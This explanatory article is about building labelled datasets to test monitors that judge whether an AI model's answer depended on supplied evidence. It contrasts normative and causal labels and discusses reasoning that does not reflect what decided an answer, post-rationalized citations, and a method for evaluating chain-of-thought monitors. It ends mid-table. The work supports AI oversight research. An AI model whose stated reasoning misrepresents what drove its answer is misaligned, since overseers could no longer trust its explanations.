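# Whether evidence should change an AI system's answer and whether it did: two kinds of ground truth for testing monitors

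## Two questions about one piece of evidence

Many AI systems answer questions using material supplied with the question. A hospital might give a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers) a patient's chart and ask it for a prescription. A search company might give one a handful of web pages and ask for a summary with citations. The people who set up such systems usually want the answer to be right and to be based on the chart or the pages. "Evidence" here means any part of the input that may bear on the answer, such as a document, a record, an image, the output of a tool or a remark by the user.

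It is hard to tell from a model's answer alone whether the answer depended on a given piece of evidence, so developers build monitors. A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that judges some property of a model's behaviour. A monitor of evidence use judges whether each answer depended on the evidence. Monitors make mistakes, and to find out how many, a tester needs a labelled dataset. Each case in the dataset has a question, some evidence, a model's answer and a label that is treated as the correct verdict. Researchers call these labels "ground truth". The tester runs the monitor on every case and counts how often its verdict matches the label.

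A label can record either whether the evidence should have changed the AI system's answer or whether it actually did, and the tester must first choose between them. The two labels differ in some cases, and in those cases a monitor that is right according to one label is wrong according to the other.

### The allergy note

Suppose a medical assistant built on a language model has to choose an antibiotic for a patient with strep throat. One line in the patient's chart records a severe allergic reaction to penicillin.

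The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) names penicillin or amoxicillin as the antibiotic of choice for strep throat. The *Streptococcal pharyngitis* treatment table from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) also puts amoxicillin first, and lists clindamycin for patients whose penicillin allergy carries a higher risk. An ideal reasoner, who knows these guidelines and draws the right conclusion from them and the chart, would name amoxicillin without the allergy line and clindamycin with it. The line should therefore change the answer. A label that records this is a normative label, written N. A pharmacist could write it before anyone had run a model, and it would hold for every model.

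A causal label, written C, records whether the evidence did change a particular model's answer. The tester runs the model with and without the allergy line, keeps everything else the same, and compares the answers. This pair of inputs is called the contrast. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester needs to run each input many times. The label applies only to that model, since a different model, or a later version of the same one, may need a different label for the same chart.

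The normative label depends on what the ideal reasoner knows, which is why the example specifies a *severe* reaction. According to the *Executive Summary* of a 2025 review of antibiotic allergy, up to 11.5% of adults in high-income countries report a penicillin allergy, and more than 90% of antibiotic allergy labels are inaccurate. A reasoner who knew this might respond to the words "penicillin allergy" alone by asking what happened, and might then choose a different drug. UCSF lists cephalexin, not clindamycin, for the lower-risk allergies. Guidelines also disagree about azithromycin. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) accepts it as well as clindamycin in severe allergy, while UCSF advises against it for strep throat. This disagreement affects which answer is correct but doesn't change N, because under either guideline the allergy line moves the reasoner off amoxicillin.

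Evidence can also be worthless. Suppose a second patient has strep throat and no allergy, and the user adds, "My guess would be azithromycin," without giving a reason. An ideal reasoner would stay with amoxicillin, but a given model may or may not. Together, the two patients cover all four combinations of whether the evidence should change the answer and whether it does.

| Evidence | What happens | Answer without it | Answer with it | Should it change the answer (N)? | Did it (C)? |
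|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy note | The model heeds it | amoxicillin | clindamycin | yes | yes |
| Allergy note | The model ignores it | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | yes | no |
| User's guess | It sways the model | amoxicillin | azithromycin | no | yes |
| User's guess | The model disregards it | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | no | no |

The model answers amoxicillin both when it ignores the allergy note and when it disregards the guess, and the causal label (C) is "no" in both cases. But ignoring the note could kill the patient, while disregarding the guess is good sense. The normative label (N) is also insufficient by itself, because it is "yes" for the allergy note whether or not the model took any notice of it. Cases where N and C differ, such as the ignored note and the persuasive guess, are called discordant cases.

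In tests, current models sometimes ignore allergy notes. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RxEval*, built 1,547 multiple-choice prescribing questions from real hospital records. They chose wrong options that only facts about the individual patient rule out. For one patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate qualified as a wrong option because it is a standard treatment that only the allergy excludes. Nitrofurantoin did not qualify because it doesn't treat pneumonia in any patient. In one error they describe, GPT-5.4 prescribed enoxaparin, a heparin-family drug, to a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 85.4% of the choices that had violated an allergy. In most of these cases, the models could apply the rule but had failed to pick up the allergy. This does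 not quite provide a causal label for the original note, because the researchers compared one mention with two rather than with none. The single mention may have influenced the models without leading them to the right drug.

Matching labels also don't guarantee a good answer. A model that reads the note about the severe reaction and switches from amoxicillin to cephalexin has changed its answer when it should have, but it has still picked a drug that UCSF reserves for milder allergies.

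### The right drug for no reason in the chart

The strep throat case has one more possible outcome, which is the main reason to make the distinction. Suppose the model names clindamycin whether or not the allergy line is present. Perhaps its training data contained many charts of allergic patients, or it learned to avoid penicillins in general. Its answer is correct for the allergic patient. N is "yes" because the line would change an ideal reasoner's answer, but C is "no" because removing the line doesn't change the model's answer.

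A test that used only allergic patients would find no errors in this model's answers. A monitor that reported "the answer depended on the allergy note" would also seem right if the tester took the correct drug as proof that the model had used the chart. The problem appears only with the next patient, who has no allergy but still gets clindamycin, although the guidelines call for amoxicillin.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this pattern in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They took drug-safety rules from published guidelines and wrote some questions with a fixed patient and others in linked pairs, where changing one fact about the patient (age, kidney function, pregnancy) changes whether the rule applies. Across 28 models, mean accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the questions with changed facts. Some of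 that gap could be because the second set is harder. The results for pairs are more informative. On average, the models answered both questions correctly in only 20.0% of pairs, and the best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, did so in 48.3%.

The models also scored higher when the changed fact made a safety rule apply (57.7% on average) than when it stopped the rule from applying (37.1%). A model that always avoids the risky drug would show a gap in the same direction, because it is right about every patient who has the danger sign and wrong about every patient who doesn't.

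Reading a model's stated reasoning does not settle whether the evidence changed its answer. Hou and colleagues examined responses in which models wrongly kept a warning after its trigger had gone. In 85.6% of them the model mentioned the changed fact, and in 69.8% it nonetheless kept the same choice of drug. (These are shares of failures, so they do not give the rate at which models neglect patient facts in general.) In one response, the medical model Lingshu-32B was given a patient whose kidney function was 52 millilitres per minute, while the rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol only below 30. The model noted the figure and wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a reduction. It then raised a general concern about tramadol building up in the body and gave tramadol as its final answer. A monitor that searched the reasoning for a mention of kidney function would have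 found one, but that mention would have revealed little about what decided the answer.

### What "faithfulness" means

Most of the research on these questions uses the word "faithfulness", which has two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu against confusing this second meaning with a sound argument for the correct answer, which can exist regardless of how the model reached its answer.

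Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference between the two meanings with a small example. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for it.) A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document. Or it may have recalled the answer from its training, which researchers call parametric memory, and then attached a document that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In both cases the document supports the answer, and the output is identical, including the citation. They consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

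Support is also different from the normative label, though it is tempting to merge them. The Berlin document fully supports the answer "Berlin", yet it should not change the answer of an ideal reasoner who already knows the capital of Germany. The allergy line is the reverse. It should change the choice of drug, but it contains nothing about clindamycin, and a checker who asked whether that line alone backs the statement "prescribe clindamycin" would have to answer no. So three terms take the place of "faithfulness" from here on:

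- A *support label* records whether a source backs a statement, whatever produced the statement.
- A *normative label* records whether the evidence should change the ideal reasoner's answer.
- A *causal label* records whether the evidence did change a given model's answer.

Researchers who agree on the mechanism sense still measure different things under its name. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the assistant says it named clindamycin because of the patient's allergy, an observer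 will expect it to name amoxicillin for a patient without the allergy. That prediction will be wrong if the assistant always names clindamycin.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the rival criteria share a general idea of faithfulness but define different quantities, and that faithfulness can only be assessed against a definite claim. With a causal label, the claim is that the evidence made a difference to the answer for a given model and contrast. This is narrower than "faithfulness" in the mechanism sense. It does not establish how the evidence worked inside the model or whether the model's own explanation is true.

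### Older forms of the distinction

Philosophers and psychologists drew similar distinctions long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. There may be good reasons for the tax, but she acts for a different one, much like the assistant that chooses clindamycin out of habit. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Motivation* (1997) describes a man who jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief, and so has a motivating reason but no normative one. If the man fails to notice that the canal is frozen, he also has a normative reason not to jump that doesn't motivate him. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of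 Normative Reasons* applies the idea of a motivating reason to beliefs as well as actions, which brings it closer to a model's answers. The fit is still loose, because a motivating reason is something the agent takes into consideration, whereas a causal label requires only an effect. In psychology, Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people judge what they can't observe from imperfect cues, such as forecasting the weather from today's temperature, an example from the Brunswik Society (2025). In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) distinguished a cue's ecological validity, meaning how well it indicates the thing judged, from its utilization, meaning how strongly it affects the judgment. He wrote that a valid cue may go unused, as with the ignored allergy note, and that utilization may exceed validity, as with the persuasive guess and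 probably many social stereotypes. However, Brunswik's validities were correlations over many situations, whereas N and C are labels for single cases, and C requires someone to change the evidence and see what happens.

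## How datasets label whether evidence should change the answer

The pharmacist who labels the allergy note needs only the guidelines and the chart. A test of a monitor may need thousands of such labels, and the people or programs that write them need a definition they can all apply in the same way. Let K stand for the background knowledge that the ideal reasoner starts from, and e for the piece of evidence. Then:

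N is 1 if the best answer given K and e differs from the best answer given K alone, and 0 otherwise.

The values 1 and 0 correspond to "yes" and "no" in the strep throat table. K includes everything the reasoner has apart from e, such as general knowledge, the relevant guidelines and the rest of the input. Much of the difficulty in writing normative labels comes from deciding what K contains.

### Changing a belief without changing the answer

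Suppose a doctor has to say whether a patient with a sore throat has strep. From K alone, she puts the probability at 0.30. She answers "yes" only when the probability is above 0.5, so her answer is "no". Then a throat swab comes back positive. Suppose a positive result is 6 times as probable in a patient with strep as in one without. This number is the swab's likelihood ratio. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she multiplies the odds of strep by this ratio. The odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, to about 2.57, and the probability becomes 2.57/3.57, or about 0.72. Her answer should change to "yes", so N = 1.

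Suppose instead that she has no swab result and notices only swollen glands, which have a ratio of 2. The odds rise to 0.86 and the probability to 0.46. She should suspect strep more, but her answer should still be "no", so N = 0. With this prior and this threshold, evidence needs a ratio above 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, to change the answer.

| Findings | Likelihood ratio | Probability of strep | Answer | N, compared with no findings |
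|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | no | – |
| Swollen glands | 2 | 0.46 | no | 0 |
| Swollen glands and fever | 4 | 0.63 | yes | 1 |
| Positive swab | 6 | 0.72 | yes | 1 |

The third row assumes that fever also has a ratio of 2, and that the two signs are independent both among patients with strep and among those without it. Fever alone would have N = 0. But if the chart already mentions swollen glands, they belong to K, and adding fever raises the probability from 0.46 to 0.63, which changes the answer. So the label for one finding depends on which other findings are present. It also depends on the threshold. A doctor who prescribes at 0.4, because she thinks a missed infection is worse than a needless prescription, should prescribe on swollen glands alone.

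*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many beliefs lead to the same best choice. A dataset that labels when beliefs should move will therefore contain more positive cases than one that labels when answers should change, and a tester has to know which kind of label the dataset uses.

### Editing the evidence until the verdict changes

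One way to get a case with N = 1 is to take a passage that settles a question and edit it to settle the question the other way. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) does this with Wikipedia's edit history. Its dataset, VitaminC, is for fact verification, where a model reads a claim and a passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or contains too little information to decide.

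The researchers collected about 200 million revisions, mostly to popular articles, and used a classifier to pick out edits that seemed to change a fact. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and judged that 107,056 of the edits did change a fact. Other annotators then wrote two claims for each edit where they could. The old sentence had to support one claim and refute the other, and the new sentence had to do the reverse. This produced 325,724 claim-sentence pairs. The researchers added another 163,180 pairs by having annotators rewrite sentences from an older dataset.

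In one example, the old sentence mentions that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and the new one calls this a superstition. Replacing the old sentence with the new one should change the verdict on the claim "Spayed animals gain weight" from "supported" to "refuted".

VitaminC contrasts two versions of the evidence, so its labels don't carry over to a test that deletes the evidence. If a reasoner already doubts that spayed animals gain weight, swapping the old sentence for the new one should change her verdict, but deleting the new sentence should not, because she would reject the claim without it. The labels are also based on judging the claim by the sentence alone, but a vet with firm views about spaying might reasonably give the same answer after reading either version.

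In VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues tested two classifiers on pairs in which the verdict should change. A classifier trained on the older dataset changed its verdict in only 56% of them, while one also trained on VitaminC did so in 86%. The normative labels were the same for both classifiers, and only the causal labels differed.

The edits cover a fairly narrow range of evidence. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) estimates that about 47% of VitaminC's real revisions change a number. A monitor could do well on changed numbers and still miss a change in a patient's history or a source's reliability.

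### Marking the sentences that matter

Other datasets leave the passage as it is and record which sentences a person needed to reach an answer. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the older dataset that VitaminC drew on, contains 185,445 claims about Wikipedia topics. One group of annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered some of them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from then decided whether Wikipedia supported it, refuted it or had too little information. If they chose "supported" or "refuted", they also selected the sentences that justified their decision. Under the guideline, those sentences alone had to give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

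These are support labels, and they become normative labels only if the reasoner may use nothing but the supplied text. In that case, the best answer without any sentences is "not enough information", and the selected sentences should change it to "supported" or "refuted", so N = 1. If the reasoner may also use background knowledge, N may be 0. For example, one FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A reasoner who already knows that the riots were in Los Angeles County, and that this county has the most people, needs neither of the selected sentences.

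The text-only rule is hard to apply strictly. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. They told annotators to choose "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships and because annotators should leave their knowledge of the world out of the decision. But knowing that people can hold two citizenships is itself knowledge of the world. Nobody could read the sentence without some background knowledge, so the guideline only limits how much of it annotators may use.

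*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions meant to require information from more than one document. Paid online workers read two Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question intended to need both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. One paragraph identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun.

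Some questions written to require two paragraphs can be answered from one. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 questions that were mostly of this kind. They sampled a few questions from each of their most productive workers, and if nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into this group. When one paragraph is enough, the other may be relevant and still have N = 0. Their example uses the bands Iron Maiden, from the UK, and AC/DC, from Australia. A reader who has the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without the AC/DC article, but needs both articles to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" The AC/DC article's label therefore depends on the question.

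### Why deleting the marked sentences may not be enough

A tester might take a FEVER claim, delete the sentences that annotators selected, and expect an ideal reasoner to withdraw the verdict. That expectation is correct only if no other sentence in the input supports the same verdict. Annotators usually stop once they have found enough evidence for the verdict, so their selection may not be exhaustive.

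Thorne and colleagues measured how much evidence the regular annotators had missed by giving 1% of the data to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence with no suggested time limit. The experts also selected 95.42% of the sentences that the regular annotators had chosen, but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences. Most of the large gaps were for claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mainly entries from his list of films. Deleting the one sentence that introduces him as an actor would leave the claim well supported.

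*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports a later check that found more omissions. After a competition on FEVER, volunteers reviewed evidence that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of sentences, each enough to support or refute a claim already labeled "supported" or "refuted". They also found that 87 claims labeled "not enough information" should have been labeled "supported" or "refuted". The organizers sampled more heavily from claims that many systems had got wrong, so these figures probably overstate the problem in the dataset as a whole.

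If the text left after deleting the selected sentences still supports the verdict, then N = 0 for the deletion, even though N = 1 for adding those sentences to an empty input. A tester who overlooks this will mark a model as ignoring its evidence when it has sensibly relied on another sentence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking models by deleting cited sentences over several rounds. They had three language models search each passage for further evidence and kept the sentences that a majority chose. This reduces missed evidence but can't rule it out. A simpler remedy is to use inputs short enough for a person to check every sentence, as with VitaminC's single-sentence passages.

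### Asking a panel of experts

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how well students judge the significance of a new finding, such as a racing heartbeat. The examiner presents a patient, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and the student rates how much the finding should raise or lower the probability of the diagnosis. No sentence in a chart can settle the right rating, so the score depends on how well the student's rating agrees with those of a panel of experts.

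*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) collects 750 such questions from ten sets of medical examinations. GPT-4o scored highest of the four models tested, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior trainees or qualified specialists. All four models are now old, but the questions can still be used as a source of labels.

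In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a version that follows each patient through the emergency room. Senior emergency physicians used real patient notes to write 194 cases, each with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step a new finding arrives, such as a laboratory result or a scan, and the physicians rate its effect on a diagnosis from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Two physicians rated all 787 items independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The physicians also wrote down their reasons, for example that a fast heart rate is a nonspecific sign that can also reflect fever or dehydration.

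The two physicians gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The third physician resolved each disagreement into a single score, but what an ideal reasoner would do remains uncertain. A monitor that differs from the consensus by one point may be no further from the truth than one of the physicians was. A dataset that keeps the separate ratings lets a tester leave out the contested items or give them less weight.

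These ratings record how a belief should change. In the worked example, swollen glands would earn a positive rating even though they should not change the answer (N = 0). To derive N, a tester needs the best diagnosis before and after each finding. Mehandru and colleagues compared how models and physicians ranked the possible diagnoses as evidence accumulated. A tester could use such rankings by setting N = 1 whenever a finding changes the top-ranked diagnosis.

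### Computing the best answer exactly

If the designer of a task chooses the probabilities, a program can work out the ideal answer without a panel. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes a game with four cues, one of which has a hidden bias. In each round the player picks a cue and sees red or green, and at the end must name the biased cue.

Suppose the biased cue comes up red 80% of the time, the others come up red half the time, and each of the four cues is equally likely to be the biased one. If cue A comes up red, the probability that it is biased rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and A becomes the best guess. If A then comes up green, its probability falls to 0.18, while each of the others rises to 0.27. The best guess should no longer be A, so the green result has N = 1. The definition doesn't settle the label for the first red result, because all four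 cues tie for the best guess at the start. The designer needs a rule for ties to label that draw.

The same method works for longer and more realistic tasks. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which evidence accumulates turn by turn, and compared seven models with a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. In its hardest task, a user's persona filters the observations, so the reasoner has to infer both what the user is like and what the observations mean. The models' updates only occasionally matched the exact result. Newer models do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that reasoned before answering came close to the exact probabilities over ten pieces of evidence, and running code let them handle problems with no exact formula. A tester could therefore use a model to compute these labels if the problem specifies its probabilities.

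Questions from ordinary life rarely settle whether evidence should change the answer. Even for a plain statement such as "this coin lands heads 90% of the time", the label also requires a model of the source, according to *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise says nothing useful, which leaves the chance of heads at one half. An ideal reasoner should then put the chance of heads at 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.82 when r = 0.8 and 0.66 when r = 0.4. If a bet on heads is worthwhile only above 0.7, the statement should change the decision when it comes from the more reliable source (N = 1) but not when it comes from the less reliable one (N = 0). An instruction to *assume* that the figure is 90% makes the answer 0.9 whatever the source, much as FEVER's guideline required annotators to work only from the selected sentences.

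### Keeping the evidence and changing the question

The two questions about Iron Maiden and AC/DC use different wording but the same articles. Kong and Li (2026) used this kind of comparison as a systematic test in *Same Evidence, Different Target*. They wrote 49 pairs of prompts about research studies. Both prompts in a pair contain the same piece of evidence, word for word, but ask about different causal claims.

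In one example, researchers want to know whether a school programme improved results, so they compare schools that adopted it with schools that did not. The comparison is fair only if results in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. The evidence is that sixth-grade mathematics results followed similar trends in both groups before the programme began. This evidence supports the comparison if the question is about sixth-grade mathematics, but is irrelevant if it is about ninth-grade mathematics.

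Kong and Li labeled evidence "Favors", "Challenges", "Unresolved" or "Wrong Target". "Unresolved" means the evidence bears on the question but is too weak to settle it, and "Wrong Target" means it bears on a different question. In every pair, one prompt is labeled "Favors" or "Challenges" and the other is labeled "Wrong Target". Two reviewers who could not see the intended labels agreed with each other on 95 of the 98 prompts, far more often than the emergency physicians did. The reviewers probably agreed more often because Kong and Li specified the study and the condition at issue, and asked for a category rather than a degree.

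To test whether three language models represented the difference, they trained a simple classifier to predict the label from each model's internal activity after it had read the prompt, without asking the model for an answer. The classifier got both prompts right in 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs, depending on the model. When they left out either the evidence or the question for one of the models, Qwen2.5, the classifier got no pair fully right. So the correct label could not be read from the wording of the evidence or the question alone. A dataset that gives each document one label, whatever the question, will therefore mislabel some cases.

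The label "Wrong Target" implies N = 0 (the evidence should not change the answer), at least for the question as Kong and Li pose it. "Favors" does not imply N = 1, because evidence can favour a condition that the reasoner already accepted, or raise its probability too little to change the answer.

### Fabricated trials and disputed norms

Careful people disagree about how an ideal reasoner should respond to some evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around such cases, MedCounterFact. They began with 203 questions from systematic reviews, which pool the results of several trials. Each question asks whether, given certain trials, an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They then created 809 cases by replacing the treatment's name throughout the question and trial reports, changing nothing else.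 The replacement was an invented word such as "blirbex", a real medical treatment for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illicit drug such as mustard gas or heroin.

Mo and colleagues gave the cases to nine models, with and without the trial reports, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. Without the reports, the models were more often uncertain about the altered treatments than about the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, and responded to mustard gas in much the same way as to blirbex. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. Even then, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. When the treatment was poisonous and the reports were present, up to 80% of the responses did not indicate that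 anything was wrong. For a different treatment, one model reasoned that "SIM card" might refer to some flat and possibly absorbable material.

A model whose answer matches the trials isn't necessarily credulous. The correct answer to 46.3% of the original questions was "no difference", and someone using common sense would often give the same answer for a bowling ball compared with a placebo. But this can't explain why the models so seldom questioned the trials.

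On one view, the models mostly behaved correctly. The questions begin "Given these studies", and a researcher who asks for a summary of some trials wants to know what those trials found. A model that rejects its documents whenever they conflict with what it learned in training would be useless for reporting new or surprising results. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts this standard. About 1,000 of its 4,900 test items pair a school science question with a made-up passage that supports a false answer, such as that wood floats because it is magnetic. The benchmark instructs the model to use only the information in the passage and counts the false answer as correct.

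The opposing view is that a medical assistant should respond as a doctor would, and a doctor who read that heroin improved patients' health would doubt the report before changing the treatment. Many people now ask chatbots health questions, and they may take a summary of fabricated trials as advice. Mo and colleagues think models should usually follow the documents they receive, though they don't prescribe one response for every case. They also think the models they tested accept implausible evidence far too readily.

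Bayes' rule helps separate the cases. Suppose a favourable trial report is 1,000 times more likely to appear if a treatment works than if it doesn't, allowing for errors and fraud. If the reasoner gives an unfamiliar drug called blirbex a 0.30 chance of working, the report raises this to more than 0.99. If she gives mustard gas a one-in-a-million chance, the same report raises it to only about one in a thousand. So N = 1 for blirbex and N = 0 for mustard gas if the question is whether the treatment works and the reasoner may use her own knowledge. If the question is what the studies reported, N = 1 for both.

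The disagreement is therefore partly about which question the user has asked. In free text, a model can answer both questions by reporting what the trials found and warning that the findings are not credible, but a multiple-choice format forces it to pick one. A tester who uses MedCounterFact should write one normative label for each reading of the question and report separately on the cases where the labels differ. Otherwise, a monitor may lose points for following a different rule from the one the tester intended.

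### Using a label again for another model

The allergy note has the same normative label for every model because every model gets the same chart and question, and the same guidelines apply. A tester can reuse any normative label across models, but someone has to check it again if the question, the rest of the input or the permitted background knowledge changes.

Search systems often break the last of these conditions. Yang and colleagues offer HotpotQA in two forms. In one, every system receives the same ten paragraphs, including the two that the question's author used, so the same labels apply to every system. In the other, each system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. A paragraph that should change the answer of a system with no other useful evidence may be redundant for one that also found a second source. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, raise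 the same difficulty because their earlier actions determine what evidence they have. Some testers therefore write the label as a rule that specifies, for example, which record an agent must check before it acts.

The background knowledge K may also differ between models if the tester defines it as what a particular model learned in training. Schuster and colleagues mention the current US president as a fact that changes over time. A news report of an election result should change a model's answer if its training data ends before the election, but not if it learned the result in training. A label written for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. A fixed K, such as a dated set of guidelines, avoids this problem, although the tester will still need to revise the label when the guidelines change.

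## How datasets label whether evidence did change a model's answer

To find the causal label for the allergy note, the tester runs the model with and without the allergy line and compares the answers. One run of each version is enough if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

As before, let e stand for the piece of evidence, and let r stand for the rest of the input. Then:

C is 1 if the model's answer to r and e together differs from its answer to r alone, and 0 otherwise.

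This has the same form as the definition of N, with a real model in place of the ideal reasoner. The tester doesn't have to decide what background knowledge the model may use, because whatever it learned in training affects both runs. When a dataset contrasts two versions of the evidence, as VitaminC does, the tester compares the model's answers under each version instead.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that earlier experiments of this kind typically used temperature zero, where the simple definition of C works.

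### Changing only the evidence

Changing only the evidence is hard because models also react to wording. Yanjiang (2026), in *When an AI Changes Its Mind*, describes an experiment by Zihao Yang and others on 919 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender, the model's top answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they reworded the question but kept every medical fact, it changed in 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the gender result alone is not enough to conclude that the patient's gender caused the changes.

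Strictly speaking, the gender swap did change those answers, so C = 1 for the edit. But the edit changed both a fact about the patient and the wording, and the label doesn't separate the two. The reworded question works like a placebo in a drug trial, showing how often the answer changes when only the wording does. Yang's team used this control to re-examine an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' demographics and of the writing style of clinical notes. Only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. If the tests used the conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

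Some effects remain after this control. In another task, a model guessed people's professions from short biographies, and swapping the gender shifted the guesses by a small amount that rewording could not explain. For the allergy note, a suitable control would be to delete a line of similar length that is irrelevant to the choice of antibiotic, such as the name of the patient's insurer. If deleting the insurer changes the prescription as often as deleting the allergy does, the tester has measured the model's sensitivity to edits and learned little about the effect of the allergy.

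### When the model's answers vary

People mostly use models at temperatures above zero, so two runs can differ by chance. Suppose a model names clindamycin in 40% of runs and amoxicillin in the rest, whether or not the chart mentions an allergy. One run with the allergy line and one without will give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so the simple definition would often give C = 1 for a line that has no effect.

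Running each version many times fixes this for the case as a whole, because the tester can compare how often each answer occurs, but it doesn't label any single run. If the model reads the allergy line and names clindamycin, the tester cannot tell what the model would have named in that same run without the line. Running the model again doesn't help, because each run involves new random picks. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 70%, but not whether a particular patient who took it would have recovered anyway.

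Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built a method around this limitation. They wanted to test monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Let X be 1 if the evidence is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the model shows some chosen behaviour, such as naming clindamycin. The total effect is the difference between two rates:

TE = Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | X = 0)

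The tester has to choose the behaviour carefully. If the allergy line changes a model's answer from amoxicillin to cephalexin, the total effect on "names clindamycin" is zero. Measuring "names something other than amoxicillin" would detect the change.

Guan and colleagues then introduce U, which is 1 if the evidence was causally responsible for the behaviour in a given run. U is generally unobservable, but the two rates limit how often it can be 1. The total effect is the share of runs that the evidence pushes towards the behaviour minus the share it pushes away, so the share pushed towards it must be at least as large as the total effect.

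This reasoning holds only if the evidence does not lower the overall rate of the behaviour, a condition that Guan and colleagues call monotonicity. Statisticians often use that word for a stronger condition, that the evidence does not prevent the behaviour in any individual run. If the stronger condition held, the total effect would exactly equal the share of runs that the evidence changed.

Dividing by the rate of the behaviour with the evidence present gives the minimum attributable fraction:

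R = TE / Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1)

This is the smallest share of the observed cases of the behaviour that the evidence can be responsible for.

### "Produced" and "changed"

Guan and colleagues illustrate the method with a multiple-choice question that has four options. Without a hint, the model guesses at random and picks each option 25% of the time. When given a hint that names one option, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses in the other 20%, so it gives the hinted answer in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85 of runs. The total effect is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, and the minimum attributable fraction is 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

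However, the model followed the hint in 0.80 of all runs and gave the hinted answer in 0.85, so it was following the hint in 16/17, or about 0.94, of the runs with the hinted answer. This is well above 0.71. The gap is easiest to see in 100 runs with the hint. Suppose that each run also has a guess that the model would have made without the hint, and that this guess is independent of whether the model follows the hint.

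| | Guess would have hit the hinted answer | Guess would have missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
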